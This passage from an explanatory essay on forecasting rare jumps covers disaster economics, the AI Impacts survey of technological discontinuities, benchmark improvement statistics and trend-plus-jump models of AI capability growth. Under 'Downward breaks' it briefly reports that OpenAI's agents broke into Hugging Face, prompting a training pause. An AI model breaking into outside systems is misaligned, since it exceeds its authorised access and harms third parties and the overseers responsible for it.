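If consumption falls by 50% in one year and γ is 4, the model multiplies the value of a dollar in that year by 16. If the same fall is spread evenly over four years, consumption falls by about 16% a year, and each year's multiplier is only 2. Barro had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that the start of a war puts a country into a state that leads to a large total loss, so the duration may be secondary. If investors respond at once to the whole expected loss, his treatment would describe them better than the year-by-year calculation,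 which assumes that they react only to each year's fall.

Ghosh and Julliard ran a test similar to the calculation for 89 quiet quarters in the peso market. They constructed the distribution of good and bad years that would explain the returns with γ = 10 while staying as close as possible to the data. They then drew 10,000 artificial histories from it, each as long as the record since 1929. Only about 2% of these histories contained a puzzle as large as the real one, so if unseen disasters explain the puzzle, the United States must have been very lucky over that period.

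That 2% alone doesn't give the probability that the disaster explanation is true, which also depends on how well the alternatives do. Economists also chose to study this puzzle because the historical returns were unusually high. A good explanation of the overall return should also help to explain why some shares earn more than others, but Ghosh and Julliard found that giving crashes more weight made the model worse at this. For ten groups of shares sorted by past performance, the original model explained 79% of the differences in average return, but it explained only 0.1% when crashes had enough weight to explain the overall return. Nearly all shares fall together in a crash, so a greater risk of crashes does little to explain why their average returns differ.

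### When one extreme observation enters the record

After a rare event happens, a forecaster can make the opposite mistake and overestimate how often it happens. Suppose the true rate is one per century. A 60-year record has a 55% chance of containing no event, which makes the observed frequency zero. Otherwise the observed frequency is at least 1.7% a year, which is above the true rate of 1%.

*The Tail that Wags the Economy* (Kozlowski, Veldkamp and Venkateswaran, 2015) uses this kind of learning to explain why US output stayed low after the 2008 financial crisis. In its model, people don't know the true distribution of economic shocks, so they estimate it from past data. Their method, kernel density estimation, places a small bell curve around every past observation and averages the curves. Each of the n observations contributes 1/n of the total probability, so an extreme observation adds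 a small bump far from the centre that shrinks only as n grows.

The shocks in the model are yearly changes in the value of business capital, after allowing for investment, depreciation and inflation. A value of 1 means no change. From 1950 onwards, most years were close to 1, and the standard deviation was 0.03. The value was 0.93 in 2008 and 0.84 in 2009. Adding the data for those two years raised the estimated chance of a value below 0.90 from almost zero to about 2.5% a year.

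The Jeffreys prior would have produced a smaller change. Its average rate is 0.5/58, or 0.9% a year, after 58 years without such a loss, and 1.5/60, or 2.5%, after one loss in 60 years. The two methods agree after the crisis, but the kernel estimate was almost zero beforehand. A forecaster makes the same mistake by treating the absence of an event from the record as evidence that it almost certainly won't happen. Both estimates then fall slowly. Under the Jeffreys prior, the rate would still be 1.7% after another 30 quiet years, and it would take 114 quiet years to return to 0.9%.

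Kozlowski and colleagues describe the change in beliefs as approximately permanent on average. People who now put the chance of a crisis at 2.5% expect occasional new crises to push their estimate back up, so on average they expect it to stay where it is. In simulations without further crises, beliefs drifted back so slowly that output over the next 30 years was almost the same. An ordinary bad year, one standard deviation below average, hardly changed beliefs because the record already contained many like it.

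In the model, higher perceived risk makes borrowing more expensive, so firms invest and hire less. Long-run output falls by 10.6%, while actual output in 2014 was about 12% below its earlier trend. If people had known the true distribution all along, output would have recovered from the same shocks. A temporary shock can therefore have a permanent effect because of what people learn from it. The size of that effect depends on the rest of the model, and without company debt, output falls by only 4.4%.

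Option prices provide some evidence that investors revised their beliefs. The average probability they implied that share returns would fall at least 30 percentage points below their mean rose from 9.3% in 1990–2007 to 11.2% in 2010–2015. This increase of 1.9 points is close to the model's 1.6, although the model's probabilities are far too low. Like the peso's forward price, option prices include a risk premium, so part of the increase may reflect greater caution rather than a higher estimated probability.

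Kozlowski and colleagues found that the 2008–09 crisis still had a large and lasting effect when they extended the record to include an earlier collapse like the one Americans had lived through. They lacked comparable data from before 1950, so they invented a history back to 1890 in which 1929 and 1930 were as bad as 2008 and 2009. The effect was only slightly smaller with this longer record, and the difference almost disappeared when they also reduced the weight of old observations by 1% a year.

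If observations lose 1% of their weight each year, one from 1929 keeps 45% of its weight in 2009. At 5% a year, a rate that can suit a drifting growth trend, it keeps less than 2%. Weighting that keeps a trend estimate up to date can therefore nearly erase the rare events of earlier generations and make the latest generation look more representative than it is. A forecaster can avoid this by estimating the growth rate from recent data and the frequency of jumps from a much longer or wider record.

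## How often technologies have jumped: the AI Impacts survey

AI's own record is too short to show how often rare jumps occur, so some forecasters have looked for a rate in the history of other technologies. In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, investigated how common large jumps are and whether anything predicts where they happen.

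### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. For some of these they found historical data on a specific metric, such as the weight of cotton that one person could gin in a day. They then compared each new data point with the trend before it:

jump in years = (progress since the last data point / earlier yearly rate) − years since the last data point

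AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a metric that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, but only five have passed, so the jump is 95 years. By this measure, if a metric stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress at once, the jump is zero.

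The survey counted jumps of more than ten years and classed those of more than a hundred years as large. A researcher also judged whether each jump was robust, meaning that it clearly departed from a well-established trend. A point far from the best-guess line is less surprising if the earlier data were sparse or noisy.

### What the survey found

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 case studies. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had one of more than a hundred:

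| | All jumps over ten years | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 (53%) | 15 (39%) | 16 (42%) | 12 (32%) |
| Trends with two or more | 14 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

The 88 jumps came from 63 events, because one event can cause jumps in several metrics. Ten of those events caused a jump that was both large and robust. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes them: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a high-temperature superconductor.

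Nuclear weapons were the clearest case of a new physical mechanism. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice that of TNT. An early atomic bomb had about 4,500 times the power of TNT, which the researchers count as a jump of about 7,000 years of progress. They found no clear progress in the cost of a given explosive effect.

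The transatlantic flight of 1919 shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. It took about 16 hours, at around four times the speed of the fastest passenger liners. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but they could not set a transatlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping, and by then they were much faster than ships. Grace argues that a forecaster who watched rockets improve faster than aircraft could plausibly have predicted the similar jump of 1957, when the first intercontinental missile flew.

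Only two of the 38 trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump of more than ten years. AlexNet's error rate in the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest was a few years ahead of the trend, but that trend was based on only two years of results. The best chess programs improved so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a 2008 rating four years ahead of the trend stands out.

Ten years is a very high threshold for a field as fast-moving as AI. At the 2019–2025 rate, METR's time horizon would double more than 18 times in ten years, so a ten-year jump from a model with a one-hour horizon would require a model with a horizon of about 400,000 hours. AlphaGo Zero's training compute was about 20 times above the path of later models, which puts it roughly two years ahead at a doubling time of 5.7 months. The absence of ten-year jumps in AI therefore does not rule out smaller jumps that would make a forecast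 for the next few years badly wrong.

### How the earlier rate changes the count

The size of a jump in years depends on the data window used to estimate the earlier rate of progress. Suppose a metric grew by 0.5 units a year for twenty years and by 2 units a year for the next five, then gained 6 units in a single year. That gain is 12 years of progress at the first rate, 7.5 years at the 25-year average of 0.8, and 3 years at the latest rate. After subtracting the year that passed, only the first rate gives a jump of more than ten years.

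AI Impacts left this choice to the researchers' judgement, within some guidelines. They assumed that a trend was linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and leaned towards exponential in ambiguous cases. They reassessed the trend at every data point. They calculated the rate as the average between the first and last points of the chosen stretch, without fitting a line. When growth seemed to speed up, they usually waited until the third point before starting a new trend, so that one jump did not immediately raise the rate they used to judge the next.

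The estimated size of a jump depends as much on the shape of the assumed trend as on the dates chosen. The rounded figures for explosives give two doublings in a thousand years. Extending them exponentially, the 11 further doublings to the atomic bomb would take about 5,600 years, not far from the survey's 7,000. Extending them linearly gives about 3 million years.

Ships are a more troubling example, because the choice of curve decides whether there were any jumps at all. With linear or exponential trends, the Royal Navy's largest warships had eleven jumps in tonnage and six in displacement between 1637 and 1876. With a hyperbolic trend, which accelerates towards infinity at a finite date, they had none. Switching to a hyperbolic trend also moves the Great Eastern, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, from about 400 years ahead of trend to 11 or 13. But the hyperbola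 would have been useless for forecasting later ships. It implied ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s, and Grace notes that on many measures it took forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the Great Eastern.

Whether the transformer would pass the ten-year test also depends on the rate of progress used for comparison. Its estimated efficiency advantage at 2017 compute levels was 77-fold. That equals about 21 years of progress at 1.23-fold a year, the average without the transformer, but 4.4 years if efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, a rate that includes the transformer's contribution.

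### Jumps and changes in growth

After a jump, a forecaster also needs to know whether faster growth will follow. Grace reports that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and that in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. In superconductors, for example, the record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year before a new family of ceramic materials appeared in 1986. The next year, one of these materials raised the record by about 57 kelvin, equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. According to the survey, the record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, a rate at which the same gain would have taken ten years.

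Part of this association may come from the way the survey measures jumps. Suppose a metric's growth rises from 0.5 to 10 units a year without a sudden shift in level, and the next reading comes two years later. The metric has gained 20 units, which is 40 years of progress at the old rate, so the survey would record a jump of 38 years. When data are sparse, the first reading after a slope change can look like a jump. The 14 trends are still a good reason to consider the possibility of faster growth after an apparent jump, but they don't show that true jumps in level usually cause the faster growth.

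### Why the totals are not a base rate

Of the trends studied, 32% had a large and robust jump. This share is not the chance that an arbitrary technology will have one, because the researchers asked the public for examples of discontinuous progress, offered a bounty for them, and searched online images for abrupt graphs. AI Impacts says the results can serve as "a loose upper bound" on how often such jumps occur in similar trends.

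Moderate selection is enough to produce a figure like this. If 10% of all technologies had a large and robust jump, and those technologies were four times as likely as others to enter the survey, they would make up 31% of it. The researchers also examined some trends only for limited periods and may have missed jumps outside them, which would make the figure too low.

The yearly rate is even less certain. Large and robust jumps occurred at an average rate of 0.1% a year across trends, but when AI Impacts pooled all the years of all the metrics, the rate of jumps was only about 0.02% a year. Pooling gives more weight to trends that include thousands of years with poor data. For example, if one trend has a jump in 100 years and another has none in 1,900, the average of their rates is 0.5% a year, but the pooled rate is 0.05%.

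The events are also unevenly spread. Four of the ten came from three closely related metrics for the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and most of the 63 events happened after 1800, a period with better data and faster progress. Applying the thousand-year average to a modern technology would mix very different periods.

### A broader sample

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors had presumably not been looking for jumps. He read about each one and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies.

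Sempere guessed that a more thorough investigation would find about a third of the big discontinuities to be large and robust in the survey's sense, which would be four out of 50, or 8%. He rounded this to about 10%. To estimate the yearly rate, he left out printing and counted the years from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that was later, to its first big discontinuity. The average wait was 88 years, so he estimated a chance of about 1% a year for technologies that have such a jump at all. Counting from each technology's first mention, and including printing, gave an average wait of 1,055 years, which lowers the yearly rate by a factor of 12.

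For AI, Sempere raised the 10% to 30% and the 1% a year to 2%, and said he was relying on forecasting experience rather than a principled method. Over ten years, the general figures give a chance of about 1%, and his AI figures give about 5.5%. Most of his AI estimate therefore comes from his judgement about AI rather than from the 50 technologies.

AI Impacts suggested in a reply that Sempere had estimated the share of all technologies that look promising after brief research, 24%, while the survey's 32% was the share of promising candidates that turned out to have a large and robust jump. Multiplying the two gives about 8%, in line with Sempere's guess. Eight of his technologies were also in the survey, where AI Impacts had found large and robust jumps in three of them, or three of seven (about 43%) if one doubtful case is left out.

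But according to the same reply, the true base rate for a single technology could be much lower. Some of Sempere's categories, such as robotics, contain many technologies, and a broad category may well include at least one jump even if jumps are rare. When Sempere divided his list into broad and narrow categories, he found big discontinuities in 24% of each, which is evidence against the idea that broad categories inflated the rate. But he had only 12 big cases in total, so he could easily have missed a real difference.

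Sempere's judgements are open to dispute as well. He counted the petroleum industry's growth after 1850 as a big discontinuity, but a critic objected that use of a product can rise suddenly without a sudden improvement in what people can do, such as heat their homes. He also included the transistor among the 12, because of a new type invented in 1959. Critics pointed out that this type was at first slower and less reliable than its predecessor, and that the cost of computation kept falling at almost the same rate. Sempere covered 50 technologies by reading briefly about the history of each, which isn't enough to settle such cases.

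### Large improvements on AI benchmarks

Machine-learning benchmarks give more direct evidence about AI. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, collected 1,552 record improvements on 435 benchmarks, with data up to November 2021. Because no benchmark had more than 13 improvements, they developed their method on speedrunning, in which players try to finish a video game as fast as possible. Their speedrunning data had 1,731 records in 25 categories.

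For the AI benchmarks, they converted each error rate p into log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, cutting errors from 2% to 1% is about as large an improvement as cutting them from 20% to 11%. They then modelled the size of improvement number t as

ln(size) = a + b × ln(t) + e

Here a is the benchmark's starting level, b sets how fast improvements shrink, and e is normally distributed noise. Each benchmark has its own a, modeled as a draw from a common distribution, so the estimate for a benchmark with three or four improvements also uses data from the others. The estimate of b was −0.57, which makes the median tenth improvement about a quarter the size of the first.

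To test the model, Erdil and Sevilla left out the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicted it. The average error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no improvement. A version in which improvements shrink exponentially did almost as well, so the data do not establish the exact form of the decline.

The frequency of jumps depends on the noise, which had a standard deviation of about 1 in natural logarithms. An improvement two standard deviations above the median is therefore e², or 7.4, times as large as the median. About 2% of the model's errors were this big, as a normal distribution would predict. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* summarises this result by saying that one improvement in fifty is more than ten times the size of recent ones. Its conclusion says "at most" one in fifty, and with a standard deviation of exactly 1, about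 one improvement in 90 would be that large.

In the fitted model, the median tenth improvement would cut an error rate from 20% to about 19%. An improvement ten times as large would cut it to about 12%. If a benchmark gets three new records a year, an improvement ten times the usual size equals a little over three years of progress. It would be obvious on a chart but much too small to count as a jump in the AI Impacts survey.

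These rates are per improvement, so the chance per year depends on how often improvements occur. At 2% per improvement and three improvements a year, a single benchmark would have a large discontinuity about every 17 years. Someone following 20 such benchmarks would see more than one a year, and might wrongly take each as a sign that AI progress as a whole had jumped.

Erdil and Sevilla did not model lasting changes in the rate of progress, because too few of their speedrunning series had one to test a model. They estimated the chance of large improvements by pooling many short records, which works only if the benchmarks have similar noise. Their model also treats each improvement as independent, but a new training method could raise scores on many benchmarks at once. Their data end before the release of today's reasoning models.

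### Does heavy investment make progress smoother?

Forecasters disagree about whether any of these rates apply to AI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues that in fields with a lot of spending and impact, most progress is gradual on most measures. When many people are trying to improve something, they have probably already found the easy ideas that would bring large gains. The Wright brothers surprised the world partly because few others were working on aircraft, and their first machine had little practical value. Christiano expects progress in machine learning to become less jumpy as the field grows.

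The AI Impacts survey offers some support for the idea that technologies improve more smoothly when more effort goes into improving them. Sixteen of its trends tracked product features, such as ship size, that are useful but usually not the product's main purpose. Grace reports that these averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Telecommunications bandwidth and particle accelerator energy, which engineers had strong reasons to improve, had no jumps of more than ten years. But she lists the effect of effort on smoothness as an open question, and the comparison could reflect which trends people suggested and which are easy to measure.

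One reply is that investment can jump too. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. A defender of gradual progress answered with a rough calculation for AI in the early 2020s. An AI project that took the same share of the US economy as the Manhattan Project might cost $1 trillion over five years, compared with about $100 million for the largest AI projects of the time. At the growth rate in OpenAI's 2018 analysis, that 10,000-fold increase would be slightly less than four years ahead of trend.

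That answer relies on a doubling time of 3.4 months, which did not last. At Epoch AI's more recent estimate of 5.2 months, the same leap would be almost six years ahead of trend. This is still below the survey's ten-year threshold, but it would make a five-year forecast badly wrong. The possible leap also shrinks as ordinary AI projects become more expensive, because their budgets get closer to the most that a government could spend.

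Critics also reply that people may not be tracking the metric that matters. GPT-3 followed the existing trend in predicting text, but it could still have been a jump in reasoning or writing code. In the TasteVal experiments, the same runs showed a sharp break in the compute multiplier but no significant break in final scores. The first transatlantic telegraph was a jump of more than 2,000 years, but only for short messages. It was so slow that a ship would have delivered anything longer than about 1,400 words sooner.

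This objection is correct, but it makes jumps easy to find afterwards. If each of 50 independent metrics had a 0.1% chance of jumping each year, the chance that at least one jumped would be about 5% each year. A base rate is therefore meaningful only if the forecaster names the metric in advance. Christiano's idea of a crowded field has the same problem. Few people were working on powered aircraft in 1903, but many had worked on balloons and airships, so whether the field was crowded depends on where one draws its boundary.

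Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could advance very suddenly, rejects the comparison with ordinary technologies. He puts AI as general as human intelligence in the same class as the evolution of human intelligence, and thinks building it will require insights researchers don't yet have. On this view, the size of the jump depends on how intelligence works, just as the power of the atomic bomb depended on nuclear physics and not on the history of gunpowder. An opponent in the same debate accepted that a new mechanism would justify a much higher estimate, but saw no sign that future AI would need one, and so started from an estimate of about 5%.

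That 5% can be consistent with Sempere's 24% because they describe different events. His figure is the chance of a big discontinuity at any time in a technology's history, while the 5% is the chance of a jump around the point where AI reaches human level. If a 24% chance were spread evenly over a century, the chance in any particular decade would be 2.7%.

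## Adding possible jumps to an AI forecast

Once a forecaster has estimated how often jumps occur, the next step is to combine that rate with the ordinary trend. A simple model splits the change over the next h years into three parts:

change = m × h + noise + jumps

Here m is the smooth trend per year, without any jumps. Jumps arrive independently at an average rate of r a year, and each raises the level by J, which can vary from jump to jump. Writing E[ ] for an average and s² for the yearly variance of ordinary noise, the forecast has

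mean = mh + rhE[J]

variance = s²h + rhE[J²]

Jumps add to the variance even if they are all the same size, because nobody knows how many there will be.

### A worked example

Suppose an index of AI capability rises by 14 points a year, and jumps of 6 points occur once every three years on average. The trend is close to the ECI's since September 2024, and the jump is about as large as Claude Mythos Preview's lead over Anthropic's earlier trend. The frequency of jumps is only an assumption.

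Over two years, the smooth trend adds 28 points. The expected number of jumps is two thirds, which adds another 4 points, so the mean rise is 32. The chance of no jump is e^(−2/3), or 51%:

| Jumps in two years | Chance | Rise, before noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 28 |
| One | 34% | 34 |
| Two | 11% | 40 |
| Three or more | 3% | 46 or more |

If ordinary noise over the two years has a standard deviation of 3 points, a forecast without jumps has a 90% interval of 23 to 33. Adding jumps widens the interval to 24 to 43, with a median of 31. Almost all the extra width is at the top, because every jump in this example is upwards.

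Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. A 6-point jump would therefore multiply the horizon by about 2.3.

The size of the largest jumps affects the interval more than the mean. If one jump in ten were 30 points instead of 6, the mean rise would increase only from 32 to 33.6, but the variance from jumps would more than triple, from 24 to 82. Jumps this large would happen once in 30 years, so a short record would probably contain none.

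A slope change needs a separate term, since its effect grows with time. If changes of size d arrive at rate q, they add qdh²/2 to the mean over a horizon h. Slope increases of 12 points per year, arriving once a decade on average, would add 2.4 points over two years, less than the jumps in the example. Over ten years they would add 60 points, compared with 20 from the jumps.

### Jumps already in the trend

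A trend fitted through past jumps already includes them, so adding expected jumps to it counts them twice. Suppose the index rose by 42 points in three years, including one 6-point jump. The average is 14 points a year, but the trend without the jump is 12. The two-year forecast should then be 28 points, with 24 from the trend and 4 from expected jumps. A forecaster who adds those 4 points to two years of growth at the 14-point average gets 32.

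The real ECI figure of 14 points a year also includes any jumps since September 2024, so it can't be used as m without adjustment. A jump near the middle of the window has extra weight in a least-squares fit, so it is safer to include the jump when fitting the line, as Epoch AI did for training compute.

If jumps continue at their past rate, separating them from the trend leaves the mean forecast at 28 but shows that the most likely outcome is below the mean, as in the transformer example.

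### Estimating the jump rate from three years of data

In practice the forecaster doesn't know r. The Jeffreys formula from the peso example gives the chance of at least one jump in the next two years as 22.5% if the last three years contained none, and 54% if they contained one. The next table keeps the smooth trend at 14 points a year and changes only the jump rate:

| Evidence about the jump rate | No jump | One | Two or more | Mean rise |
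|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be one every three years | 51% | 34% | 14% | 32 |
| Estimated, no jump in three years | 77% | 15% | 7% | 30 |
| Estimated, one jump in three years | 46% | 28% | 26% | 34 |

A single observation therefore moves the mean by 4 points and more than triples the chance of two or more jumps. But the table assumes the same smooth trend in both cases. If the forecaster knows only that the index rose by 42 points in three years, calling 6 of them a jump also lowers the smooth trend from 14 to 12 points a year. The mean forecast is then 30 points whether the record includes a jump (24 + 6) or not (28 + 2).

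So with this prior, the mean doesn't depend on whether the forecaster calls the unusual rise a jump, but the standard deviation from jumps is 4.5 points if the record contains none and 7.7 if it contains one. A forecaster who can't decide whether a rise was a jump needn't worry much about the central figure, but should report the wider interval.

Historical frequencies are little help with jumps of this size. A six-point jump equals about five months of progress, while the AI Impacts survey counted only jumps equal to more than ten years of progress.

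### A plateau unless there is another breakthrough

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data fit a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They first fitted a single S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models. Its inflection point, where growth in hours starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, before the paper was published.

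That date depends on how Ge and colleagues fitted the curve. They fitted it to the horizons themselves, while METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons. An error of 25% is one hour for a model with a four-hour horizon and one minute for a model with a four-minute horizon. After squaring, the first error counts 3,600 times as much, so the newest models almost entirely determine the curve. Fitting it this way is much like using a very short data window.

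Their main model has two parts, base ability and reasoning ability, each with its own S-curve. Reasoning ability multiplies base ability, so total ability can keep growing quickly while one part levels off, provided the other is still improving. The estimated inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The model's forecasts nearly matched METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then levelled off.

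Ge and colleagues also proved that a product of several S-curves can look roughly exponential until the last inflection point. But in the simplified version they analysed, growth on a logarithmic scale can only slow down, because each component contributes less as it matures. The fitted model can reproduce the 2024 speed-up in METR's record because its reasoning term applies only to models trained to reason.

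In the trend-plus-jumps model, this forecast corresponds to an m close to zero after mid-2026, with all later growth coming from new breakthroughs. Ge and colleagues leave it to experts in the field to estimate the chance of another breakthrough. If we count reasoning as the only breakthrough in seven years of data, the Jeffreys formula gives a 31% chance of another within two years.

An S-curve reaches half its maximum at its inflection point, so we can calculate a rough ceiling. METR's long-run trend gives a horizon of about five hours for early July 2026. Even if base ability and reasoning could each double, the horizon could not exceed 20 hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached about a working week in METR's November update. That counts against the plateau unless a new breakthrough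 explains the difference. Ge and colleagues did not define in advance what would qualify as a breakthrough, so their forecast is hard to test.

### A temporary period of fast growth

Another forecast from early 2026 was that the faster growth since 2024 would slow during 2026 and return to one doubling every seven months by 2027. The reasoning was that developers had been raising the share of compute they spent on reinforcement learning. Raising it from 1% to 50%, for example, gives reinforcement learning 50 times as much compute without any growth in the total, but developers can do this only once.

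Two years of doubling every 3.5 months produce 6.9 doublings, compared with 3.4 at the slower rate. If growth then returned to the slower rate, horizons would stay about ten times longer than on the old path. For a long-range forecaster, this is a permanent jump spread over two years.

The next table extends Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon from February to September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra:

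| Assumption | Horizon in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ceiling of the two-part S-curve | 20 hours |
| Immediate return to doubling every seven months | 24 hours |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 35 hours |
| Doubling every four months | 40 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days | 62 hours |
| Reported for GPT-6 Astra | About 40 hours |

The result fits a doubling time of about four months, but the starting point is very uncertain. If Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon was 20 hours, which is well within METR's interval, then the horizon doubled once in seven months to reach 40 hours. METR also changed its tasks in November. The trend is better evidence than this pair of models, and Faisal gives its doubling time as 3.6 months. By that measure, the slowdown hadn't clearly begun by late 2026, though the forecast gave it until 2027 to begin.

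Broader scores don't show a slowdown either. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

Results on real work are more mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. When METR's type of curve is fitted to these figures, the 50% horizon grows from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, but the 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes.

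These are rough calculations from two groups of tasks, and staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. But the calculations help explain why Naam finds much slower growth than METR's chart implies. He uses the 80% level, and the agents improved more on long tasks than in reliability on short ones. A forecaster could see continued fast growth or a near standstill in the same data, depending on which success rate they choose.

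### Growth that keeps accelerating

The AI Futures Project, known for its *AI 2027* scenario, allows each doubling of the time horizon to come faster than the last. Small differences in this assumption have large effects. Going from an 80% horizon of four hours to one working year, or 2,000 hours, takes about nine doublings. If every doubling takes four months, the increase takes three years. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes about two years, and if each takes 10% longer, it takes about four and a half. METR notes that this setting alone can move the project's forecast date for an automated coder between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data to estimate it.

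An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5 months. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Only part of that shift came from new data. He also reduced the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, which brings the date forward by about six months if the horizon doubles every four months.

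Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were looking for alternatives to the time horizon by August 2026 (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They doubted that anyone could say what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They extrapolated uplift minus one, so an engineer who works 1.5 times as fast with AI today would work twice as fast after that quantity doubles once, and three times as fast after it doubles again.

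METR's study of Anthropic surprised Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculated that AI assistance alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that speedup by November 2026. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning a system that a company would choose over the best human research team.

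Their model had therefore allowed for acceleration, but less than occurred. Earlier, they had overestimated the pace of progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

The new forecast also depends heavily on how they use one uncertain estimate. Keeping only the model runs that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman researcher. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May made the dates later, because it implied slower growth between the two months. Extrapolating self-reported gains in staff productivity gave a date of mid-2028. By December 2026 there was evidence that progress had accelerated at Anthropic, but the size of the speed-up was still very uncertain, and nobody could yet check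 the forecasts for 2027.

### Forecasting from inputs

Instead of extending a capability trend, a forecaster can predict the inputs that drive it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, did this with research compute, which includes both experiments and the training of final models. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A. Efficiency improves as developers use more compute for experiments, E:

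growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

Here λ measures the benefit of extra experiments, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Steady growth requires the top and bottom of the fraction to rise at the same rate, so A eventually grows λ/β times as fast as E. If training and experimental compute grow together,

horizon growth = ε × (1 + λ/β) × compute growth

where ε is the percentage gain in the horizon from 1% more training compute. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. Slower compute growth has two effects here, because it slows both training and the discovery of better methods.

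Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which has models of several sizes built with the same methods. Horizons rose with compute at a similar rate across the two families and several benchmarks. The gains levelled off somewhat at the largest sizes.

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The date for a one-month horizon at 50% reliability moved from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability the delay was seven years, because models reach the harder standard later, so more of the progress falls in the slow period. When they allowed for diminishing returns to compute, the delay for a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

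With this method, a forecaster can anticipate a slowdown before it appears in any capability score, but must still choose a data window to estimate how much horizon growth comes with a given amount of compute growth. Suppose longer training runs become impractical and research compute grows 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Horizon growth would fall by about 20%. The doubling time would rise from 196 to about 246 days with METR's record since 2019, or from 89 to about 112 days with the record since 2024, so the choice of window would still change the forecast more than the slowdown would.

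Whitfill and colleagues also assume that compute, not labour, limits research, which rules out a large speed-up from AI researchers alone. METR concluded that AI assistance, not faster compute growth, caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, which challenges that assumption. But Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

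### Downward breaks

A model with only upward jumps understates the risk that progress will be interrupted. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement-learning training after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. In September, it paused training of its most capable models. The interruption was short, and by 19 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which matched Anthropic's Claude Fable on the ECI, according to Zvi in *AI #195*.

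At 14 points a year, losing two weeks of progress leaves the index about half a point lower than it would have been, which is too little to detect. A six-month stop would leave it 7 points lower, a bigger change than the upward jump in the worked example. Some of the loss is temporary if researchers keep finding better methods during the pause and use them afterwards. If all work stops, later models stay six months behind the old path even after growth returns to its usual rate.

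Adding six-month pauses to the model, at an average of one every five years, would lower the mean two-year rise from 32 to about 29 points and increase the variance due to breaks from 24 to about 44. Upward and downward breaks partly cancel in the mean, but both widen the forecast's range.

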